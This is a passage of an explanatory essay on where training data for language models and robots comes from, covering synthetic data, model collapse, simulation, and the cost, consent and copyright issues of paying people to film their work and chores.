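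Mandal and colleagues report a larger saving, a factor of 16, on three tests of knowledge and reasoning, but that figure is less reliable. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical judgement with two options per question, their methods and the ensemble scored between 67% and 68%. These scores are within about one standard error of each other, yet the savings calculated from them range from 8-fold to 17-fold. A score of 68% is also low when guessing gives 50%. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading models in the 2026 BabyLM contest, trained on only 10 million words, were close to guessing on a similar test.

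It is uncertain whether such savings would carry over to the largest models. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens and predict that the fivefold saving will persist beyond that. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) found that computation substitutes less well for fresh text as models grow and data becomes more plentiful. Even if a fivefold saving applied to a training set of 40 trillion tokens, the refitted Chinchilla formula suggests it would lower the loss by only about 0.01 nats.

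These methods are therefore more promising for small, specialised collections. In one test, Kim and colleagues trained an existing model further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, slightly better than the 39.2% of a model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. Part of the gain came from updating the models after smaller batches of text than the comparison model used. A saving of this size would also matter for small collections of robot recordings with touch data, but the experiments used only text.

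### Text written by models

A model can also reword existing documents. This gives a learner the same facts in sentences it hasn't memorised, so it has to rely more on their meaning. Yang and colleagues found that repeating text exactly and rewording it taught models to use context in different ways.

Generated text helps, but the gains are small for the amount of text involved. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, 32 rewritten versions of each document were as useful as 1.48 times as much original text. Joining the versions into one long document raised this to 1.80 times. On average, each rewritten version was therefore as useful as 1.5% to 2.5% of a new original document.

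Developers now combine several kinds of generated text. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that the Russian company Yandex trained on natural text, web pages expanded by a model, corrected solutions to existing problems, and problems written from scratch. Some methods that helped in shorter training runs, including one for adding factual data, did not always help in the full run. Results from experiments with 200 million tokens may also fail to carry over to larger runs.

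Rewriting doesn't cure reporting bias either, since 32 versions of every account leave burned hands looking as common as safe grips.

Generated data is more useful when something can check it, so it is much more useful for computer work, where tests can be quick and strict, than for dealing with people. Suppose a model writes 1,000 short programs and 200 are correct. If automated tests accept every correct program and only 1% of the wrong ones, they keep 200 correct programs and 8 wrong ones. The model can then train on a set that is 96% correct, although only 20% of its attempts were. Now suppose it writes 1,000 pieces of advice about calming an upset neighbour, of which 200 are good. If a second model accepts all the good advice and half of the bad, only a third of the accepted advice is good.

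### When models learn from models

If each new model trains only on text from the previous one, output quality declines over the generations. Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to this problem, called model collapse, in 2024. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) explains it as a gradual loss of information about the real data.

Rare events are especially likely to disappear when models train on generated data. Suppose 1,000 real records include one burned hand, and a model that has learned this frequency generates 1,000 new records. The chance that none of them mentions a burn is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A second model trained only on those records would then have no examples of burns to learn from, and neither would any model after it. If each model generates 1,000 records to train the next, burns disappear by the tenth set of generated records in about 84% of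 cases. The average frequency over many such chains stays the same, because burns become too common in a few of them.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that adding each generation's output to the original data, instead of replacing that data, prevented this collapse. In the example, keeping the 1,000 real records guarantees that every later model is trained on at least one burn.

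*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that even when collapse is avoided, a model trained on real data plus too much generated data can do worse than one trained on the real data alone. Kim and colleagues found a case where adding generated data helped. They had a model with 300 million parameters write new text, then trained a new model of the same size on that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model's loss was about 3.43 nats, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained on the original text alone.

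### Can generated data contain anything new?

This result seems to conflict with a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let W be some fact about the world, X the recordings that depend on it, and Y anything a program produces from X. Then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Suppose a drawer opens on 80% of pulls, but a video shows ten pulls of which nine succeed. A program could write a million stories in which the drawer opens 90% of the time, and none of them would bring a learner closer to the true figure.

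Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, accept the theorem but argue that it is a poor guide to training, because it assumes a learner with unlimited computation, which would already know everything that follows from X. A real learner may have the rules of chess and still play badly. AlphaZero started with only the rules and, by playing against itself, learned superhuman strategies that took up megabytes. It gained no information in the theorem's sense, because the rules and the training procedure already determined the result.

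The researchers propose a measure called epiplexity for the patterns that a limited learner can extract from data. Among all programs P that run within a given time limit, they look for the one that minimises

length of P + average of log₂(1/P(X))

The first term is the number of bits needed to write the program, and the second is the number needed to record the data with the program's help. Epiplexity is the length of the best program. For that program, the second term measures how much still looks random to the learner.

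They tested the idea on rows of 64 cells, each either on or off. At each step, a fixed rule sets every cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Given the first row, a language model had to predict the row 48 steps later. Under rule 15 the pattern was simple, so the model learned it quickly and had little more to learn. Under rule 30 the model made no progress, because the result looked random. Under rule 54 it kept improving with more computation and learned the most structure. The three rules are equally short, so what a model can learn from generated data depends on how the program produces it.

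Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that data with high epiplexity isn't necessarily useful for a particular task. Learning rule 54 won't help a robot open a drawer unless some of the same patterns occur in both tasks.

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) tested how much carries over. They started with two untrained networks, one that wrote small computer programs and one that learned to predict their output. They rewarded the first for programs that would push the second further in the direction it had been learning. A reward for difficulty alone would have favoured programs that added random output.

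The second network became steadily better at predicting real text, images, speech and melodies without training on any of them. Its loss fell as a power law as computation increased, with exponents similar to those for training on real data. The researchers did use some real text and DNA to choose training settings, so the system depended slightly on real data. The network seems to have learned general patterns, such as copying and repetition, that occur in many kinds of data. According to Xinhua's *Study finds AI can learn without real-world data* (2026), the researchers stressed that the method can't teach facts about the real world, though it might help later models learn them more efficiently.

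So generated data can teach a model to draw conclusions from information it already has. It can't show which drawer sticks or how often people in a particular town refuse help. For those facts, the training data needs another source, Z, and the limit becomes

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X, Z; W)

Z can be the result of running a program, a person's judgement or a measurement on a real robot. If one attempt in five succeeds, learning whether an attempt succeeded gives at most 0.72 bits. That is very little compared with the size of a video, but it can be the information the recordings lacked.

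A physics engine, a program that calculates how objects move, is another such source. Its equations are based on centuries of measurement and theory that home videos may not reveal. But it still needs the right values for each object. It can calculate how hard a robot must grip a wet plate for any given friction, and a robot can practise with many friction values, but someone has to measure a real plate to find out which value applies.

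### Simulated objects

Developers have long used physics engines to teach robots to walk, and now use them for finer work such as aligning gears and connecting cables. Docca describes Isaac Lab 3.0, NVIDIA's November 2026 software for training thousands of simulated robots at once. It uses a physics engine called Newton to model cables, cloth, hands with many joints, and how a strawberry deforms in a robot's grip. On one test of handling objects by sight, Isaac Lab 3.0 trained robots up to 2.5 times as fast as the previous version.

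Doherty (2025), in *How to train generalist robots with NVIDIA’s research workflows and foundation models*, reports that robots trained on both simulated practice and real demonstrations did 38% better on average than robots trained on real demonstrations alone, even with 400 real demonstrations. Matching the camera angle and varying the simulated scenes mattered more than making the scenes look realistic.

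Building a simulated scene by hand takes a lot of work, so NVIDIA has also tried generating videos of a robot. In *DreamGen*, Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025) adapted a video generator to a humanoid robot using 2,884 recordings of it picking things up and putting them down. They gave the generator a photograph of a scene and an instruction such as "water the flowers", and it produced a video of the robot doing so. A second network then estimated the robot's movements from the video, and the robot trained on the videos and the estimated movements.

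The table gives success rates on real robots, with partial credit on some tasks. For the new behaviours and new places, the robot's final training used only generated video. For the practised tasks, the researchers added generated videos to a few real demonstrations, usually 10 to 13 per task.

| Test | Without generated video | With generated video |
|---|---|---|
| 14 new behaviours, familiar place | 11.2% | 43.2% |
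| 13 tasks in new places | 0% | 28.5% |
| 4 practised tasks, humanoid | 37% | 46.4% |
| 3 practised tasks, Franka arm | 23% | 37% |
| 2 practised tasks, low-cost arm | 21% | 45.5% |

Fifty generated videos of each new behaviour were enough for a large gain in success rates, but the results varied widely. The success rate rose from 50% to 95% for watering flowers and from 0% to 55% for using a vacuum cleaner, but reached only 20% for ironing a shirt and 10% for closing a lunchbox.

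These results are consistent with the data processing inequality because DreamGen combined information from two sets of recordings. The video generator had already learned what watering and vacuuming look like from a large collection of ordinary video, and it learned how this robot moves from the 2,884 recordings. DreamGen also needed a photograph of each new place before generating videos of it. Any mistake the generator makes about how objects behave can end up in the robot's training, and the team found that robots were more capable when the generator simulated physics more accurately and followed instructions more closely.

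More generated video also brought diminishing returns. In a simulated kitchen test with up to 333 times as many generated examples as original demonstrations, each doubling of the generated examples raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. Robots trained only on generated examples succeeded in 20.6% of attempts across 24 tasks.

Real demonstrations of the task itself still help a lot. According to Docca, GR00T 2's average success rate across 50 tasks rose from 71% after one demonstration of each task to 95% after five.

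### Simulated people

People are harder to simulate than objects because no equations can replace the missing records. A physics engine can use a pan's weight and handle position to calculate whether the pan will tip, but nothing similar can calculate whether a cook will accept help. A simulated cook has to come from a model trained on records of people, so it has the same gaps and errors as those records. For example, language models used in place of survey participants gave more trusting answers than the real people did.

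Suppose a robot in training scores +1 for unrequested help that a person welcomes and −2 for help that annoys them. If a share *p* of people welcome it, the average score is

*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 2

Helping without asking is worthwhile only if more than two thirds of people welcome it. If 60% of real people welcome it but 75% of simulated people do, the robot will predict an average score of +0.25 and get −0.20. Practising in a million simulated homes would only increase its confidence in the wrong choice.

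Such an error is also harder to find and correct. An engineer can squeeze a real strawberry, adjust the simulation until the two match, and repeat the test with another strawberry. A test on a person is harder to repeat, because the person remembers the last time the robot interfered and may react differently the next time. Still, a fairly small amount of real data can correct a simple average. Offering help to 100 different people would measure the 60% with a typical error of about 5 percentage points, which is enough to show that the simulated 75% is probably too high.

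## What does new data cost, and who may collect it?

Simulations and generated videos still depend on recordings of the real world. In 2026, companies began paying people to make such recordings on a very large scale, mostly with head-mounted cameras. There is plenty of everyday life to film. If 8.2 billion people are each awake for 16 hours a day, they live through about 130 billion waking hours daily, or 10 million every seven seconds. But someone has to pay for each recorded hour, the people in view may have to consent, and a model may learn little from the recording.

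### Cameras in factories and kitchens

The Chinese online retailer JD.com has announced one of the largest data collection plans. According to Gasgoo's *JD.com to Build World's Largest Embodied Intelligence Data Collection Center* (2026), JD wants 5 million hours of video of people in the first year and more than 10 million within two years, plus 1 million hours of robot data. It would recruit over 100,000 of its own staff and up to 500,000 other people, who would each need to record about 17 hours on average to reach 10 million. The news site Rest of World describes the start of the project in the city of Suqian, where residents of a "data collection neighborhood" film their own chores and workers at a care home and a kiwifruit farm wear head cameras. In November, Cao Peng, who chairs JD's technology committee, said the project had recorded over 100,000 tasks in more than 100 kinds of setting.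 A task can last seconds or hours, so this doesn't show how close JD is to its target.

Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, collects video through a phone app. Figure's *Introducing Index* reports that users upload 30 minutes of video every second, or 43,200 hours a day. At that rate, the company would receive 10 million hours in under eight months. The start-up Memories.ai makes a small camera that people wear on the head, chest or wrist while doing paid recording tasks. The company told Fortune that its network recorded more than 1 million hours in a month and that it aims for 10 million by March 2027 (Shao, 2026, *In the Race for Robot Training Data*).

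Maxinsights, a Silicon Valley data company, relies on far fewer people. In the Chinese interview *对话Maxinsights*, published by 钛媒体, its founder says the company holds nearly 2 million hours and can collect up to 450,000 a month. It has about 4,000 collectors, so each has contributed roughly 500 hours on average, compared with 17 in JD's plan. Variety matters more than length in such recordings, so an hour of JD's video could be worth more if its participants do different things.

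The target of 10 million hours comes from the industry. Gasgoo's *Embodied Intelligence Data, How Long Until Supply Is Sufficient?* (2026) cites one company's estimate that the world had 500,000 hours of good data in early 2026 and needed 10 million to train a general robot model, "a gap exceeding 99%". The gap is actually 95%, and Maxinsights alone now claims to have four times the estimated world total. Nobody has shown that 10 million hours would be enough. Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, told Rest of World that the idea of building capable robots from such data is "just very unproven".

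### What 10 million hours would cost

The person wearing the camera receives only a small part of the price. Rest of World interviewed Gao Bo, a mother in Shandong who films her chores for six hours a day at 20 yuan ($3) an hour. The company that buys or sells the footage also pays for cameras, recruitment, storage, labelling and checks. An unnamed expert quoted in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) puts the cost of capturing an hour at about 100 yuan and the cost of preparing it for training at 500 to 700 yuan. For 10 million hours, that comes to

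10 million × (100 + 500 to 700) = 6 to 8 billion yuan

or about $0.9 billion to $1.2 billion.

A cost of 600 to 800 yuan an hour is probably too high for ordinary footage, because data recorded without a robot sells for 100 to 300, according to *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026), a report on the trade by the business site Huxiu. Buyers who want particular lighting or movements pay more, and EconoTimes notes that they may also forbid the seller to offer the same recordings to anyone else. Preparing the data is also getting cheaper. JD says its processing costs have fallen more than tenfold, according to Huxiu.

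Memories.ai had raised $16 million in venture capital when it announced its first million hours of data. At 100 yuan an hour, capturing them would have cost about $15 million, so it must have paid much less or covered the cost with sales.

Teleoperation is harder to price because robots spend so much time idle. insidecm's *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* works out the cost from published figures for the robot maker AgiBot's data centre. A reporter saw one robot station record about 200 clips in a day. At 10.7 seconds each, those clips total 36 minutes of data. Recording them took at least one operator a full shift, and the robot lost about 281 yuan in value that day. Over the centre's first nine months, though, each robot averaged only 6.6 minutes of data a day. Later output may be higher, since the centre was new.

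| Type of data | Yuan per hour | 10 million hours, billion yuan |
|---|---|---|
| First-person video, cost to capture and prepare (EconoTimes) | 600 to 800 | 6 to 8 |
| Data recorded without a robot, sale price (易) | 100 to 300 | 1 to 3 |
| Teleoperation, sale price (易) | 500 to 1,000 | 5 to 10 |
| Teleoperation, cost at a busy station (insidecm) | 740 to 890 | 7.4 to 8.9 |
| Teleoperation, cost at the average station (insidecm) | 3,990 to 4,800 | 40 to 48 |

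The teleoperation costs cover only labour and the robot, not labelling or premises. Equipment also limits how many people can take part. *AoE* (2026) proposes recording with an ordinary smartphone hung from the neck. Its supplement estimates that a teleoperation set costs over $50,000 per participant and a handheld gripper $300 to $800.

Ten million hours of prepared video would cost about as much as training one of the largest AI models. In 2024, Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI projected in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the largest training runs would cost over $1 billion by 2027. A leading AI company could therefore afford that much video, but it could not afford to solve every problem by recording more. The trend in the Open-HumanWAM tests implied that a robot would need 40 billion hours of human video to reach 90% success in unfamiliar conditions. At 600 to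 800 yuan an hour, that would cost 24 to 32 trillion yuan, or about $4 trillion.

### How much footage goes to waste

Few companies publish the share of video they discard. Maxinsights' founder declined to give a figure, saying rejected video goes back for reprocessing. When the Huxiu reporter tried one crowd-work platform, it accepted 20-odd minutes out of about 30, so it rejected at most a third. The reporter earned less than 10 yuan. At the base rate of 20 yuan per accepted hour, a worker needs almost an hour of approved video to cover the discounted camera rent of 19 yuan a day. Buyers may reject more video later. The Open-HumanWAM researchers removed 52% of the video they had gathered.

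Unusable footage costs a company less if it is rejected before preparation. Suppose capture costs 100 yuan an hour, preparation costs 600 yuan an hour, and half of all footage is unusable. If the company rejects the bad half before preparing it, each usable hour costs 100 ÷ 0.5 + 600 = 800 yuan. If it rejects the bad half afterwards, each usable hour costs (100 + 600) ÷ 0.5 = 1,400 yuan. Keeping bad footage can also harm training. Huxiu reports that JD compared 10,000 hours of carefully checked data with 10,000 hours of flawed data. Adding more of the flawed data did not make the robot more accurate overall, and it made the robot worse on some tasks.

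Like the Open-HumanWAM filters, commercial quality checks remove footage that would help a model predict people. Maxinsights counts time spent scrolling on a phone or scratching as invalid, although people at home do a lot of both. Figure discards clips that closely resemble earlier ones, then balances the rest by type of task. This saves computation but removes information about how often people do each thing. A model trained on the balanced set could learn how people descale a kettle but badly overestimate how often they do it.

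### Consent at work

Shoba Kirubakaran packs aprons in a textile factory in Karur, southern India. She had been told to wear a camera three times before she learned from NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) that the footage would train robots to do her job. "Nobody told me anything about it," she said. She earns $90 a month working six days a week, or about 40 cents an hour. A Chinese seamstress in the Huxiu report receives an extra 10 yuan ($1.50) for each hour she wears a camera, nearly four times Kirubakaran's hourly wage.

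Nobody told Kirubakaran what the camera was for. Astha Kapoor, who studies technology's effects on people at the Aapti Institute, calls the unexplained recording "exploitation of labor". DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) reports that many factory workers fear surveillance and job losses, and feel the law does not protect them. Ravi Shankar, who runs Objectways, a company in Karur that sells such recordings, says his Indian clients want robots for work they can't find people to do, such as tapping rubber trees. He expects robots in India to cost more than human labour, which may be true for now.

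Some participants are glad to have the work. Gao Bo can earn money while looking after her teenage son, and told Rest of World that nobody had paid her to cook and do laundry before. She chose the job and knows why she is filming, but a factory worker whose manager hands out the cameras has much less freedom to refuse.

European regulators also said, in 2020 guidance on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, that an employee's consent is seldom freely given because the employer has too much power. An employer in the EU would therefore usually need another legal ground, such as a legitimate business interest that outweighs the worker's right to privacy. An employer could more easily make that argument for a safety camera than for selling footage to a robot maker. India passed a data protection law in 2023, but companies' main duties under it begin only in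 May 2027, according to the timetable the government published in November 2025.

### Everyone else in the picture

The person wearing the camera can't consent for a child who walks into the kitchen. Cameras with a wider view make this problem worse. Maxinsights' first headset had six cameras covering 270 degrees to keep the wearer's hands in view, but a field of view that wide also takes in most of the room.

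The GDPR exempts purely personal and household activities, but filming a family dinner for a company is unlikely to qualify. Without the exemption, the company needs a legal ground for recording each recognisable person. California and several other US states require everyone in a private conversation to agree before anyone records the audio.

Illinois goes further with biometric data. A company must get written consent before it scans the geometry of someone's face or hands, and people can sue for $1,000 to $5,000. *Delivery robots need consent and trust, not only cameras* (Neely, 2026) describes class actions by two Chicago residents who allege that Coco Robotics and Serve Robotics used their delivery robots to scan customers' faces and hands, then trained AI on the data. Both companies deny it and say they collect only navigation data. Software that prepares first-person video also measures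 the wearer's hands, but it is unclear whether the law covers measurements that aren't used to identify anyone.

Blurring faces protects bystanders, but it removes the frown or glance that shows how someone feels about being helped. If recorders avoid filming other people altogether, the data shows only chores done alone. The need for permission therefore limits what a machine can learn about dealing with people more than what it can learn about handling plates.

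Companies that already hold behavioural records face fewer practical obstacles, but the GDPR still applies to them. In urgent proceedings in May 2025, a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users. Users could object, and Meta's plan excluded private messages.

### Who owns a recording

Copyright matters most for text and video that already exist. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a US judge ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Days after the ruling, another judge sided with Meta in a similar case but suggested that authors with better evidence of lost sales could win. In Germany, a Munich court ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had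 infringed copyright because its models could reproduce song lyrics. All three rulings came from lower courts, so other courts need not follow them. EU law allows companies to copy works for data mining if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not reserved the right.

Licensing existing video can cost more than filming new scenes. Entrepreneur cites a Bloomberg report that video creators were selling unused footage to AI companies for $1 to $4 a minute, or $60 to $240 an hour. Even at the lowest price, licensing 2.5 billion hours of YouTube video would cost $150 billion.

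Copyright does little to help the people in the new recordings. It protects the footage, but a contract can assign those rights to the company, and the US Copyright Office does not register everyday movements. A seamstress therefore can't claim royalties for the way she guides cloth under a needle, and has to negotiate her pay before she puts the camera on.

### Who is missing

Companies record where labour is cheap and people agree to be filmed. Factory work is easy to record because one manager can put cameras on hundreds of workers, although Rest of World found that some factory owners refuse for fear of slowing production. China's purpose-built collection centres are mostly in large cities, according to The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data*. The head of one robot company complains in Yicai Global's *China's Embodied AI Boom Runs Into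 Data Quality Bottleneck* (2026) that these centres lack the complexity of actual factories and shops.

Robots trained on data from one region can make physical mistakes in another. An Objectways employee told NPR that a robot trained on the steel plates common in India might grip an American ceramic plate hard enough to smash it. Objectways therefore also pays Americans to film their own housework.

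Differences between people are harder to spot. Figure counts the tasks, objects and places in its collection, but does not report the ages or physical abilities of the people in it. Suppose 10% of most people lift a full pan with both hands, but 80% of people with a weak grip do. If people with a weak grip make up 1% of the recordings and the model can't tell who they are, it will learn an overall rate of

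0.99 × 10% + 0.01 × 80% = 10.7%

and apply it to everyone. A robot helping a woman with arthritis would then expect her to have a free hand when she usually doesn't.

One percent of 10 million hours is 100,000 hours, which would probably be plenty to learn from if the model could detect signs of a weak grip. But a larger dataset does not help people whom nobody records. A robot carer would have to help with bathing, dressing and taking medicine, which are among the most private things people do at home, so few people will film them for 20 yuan an hour.
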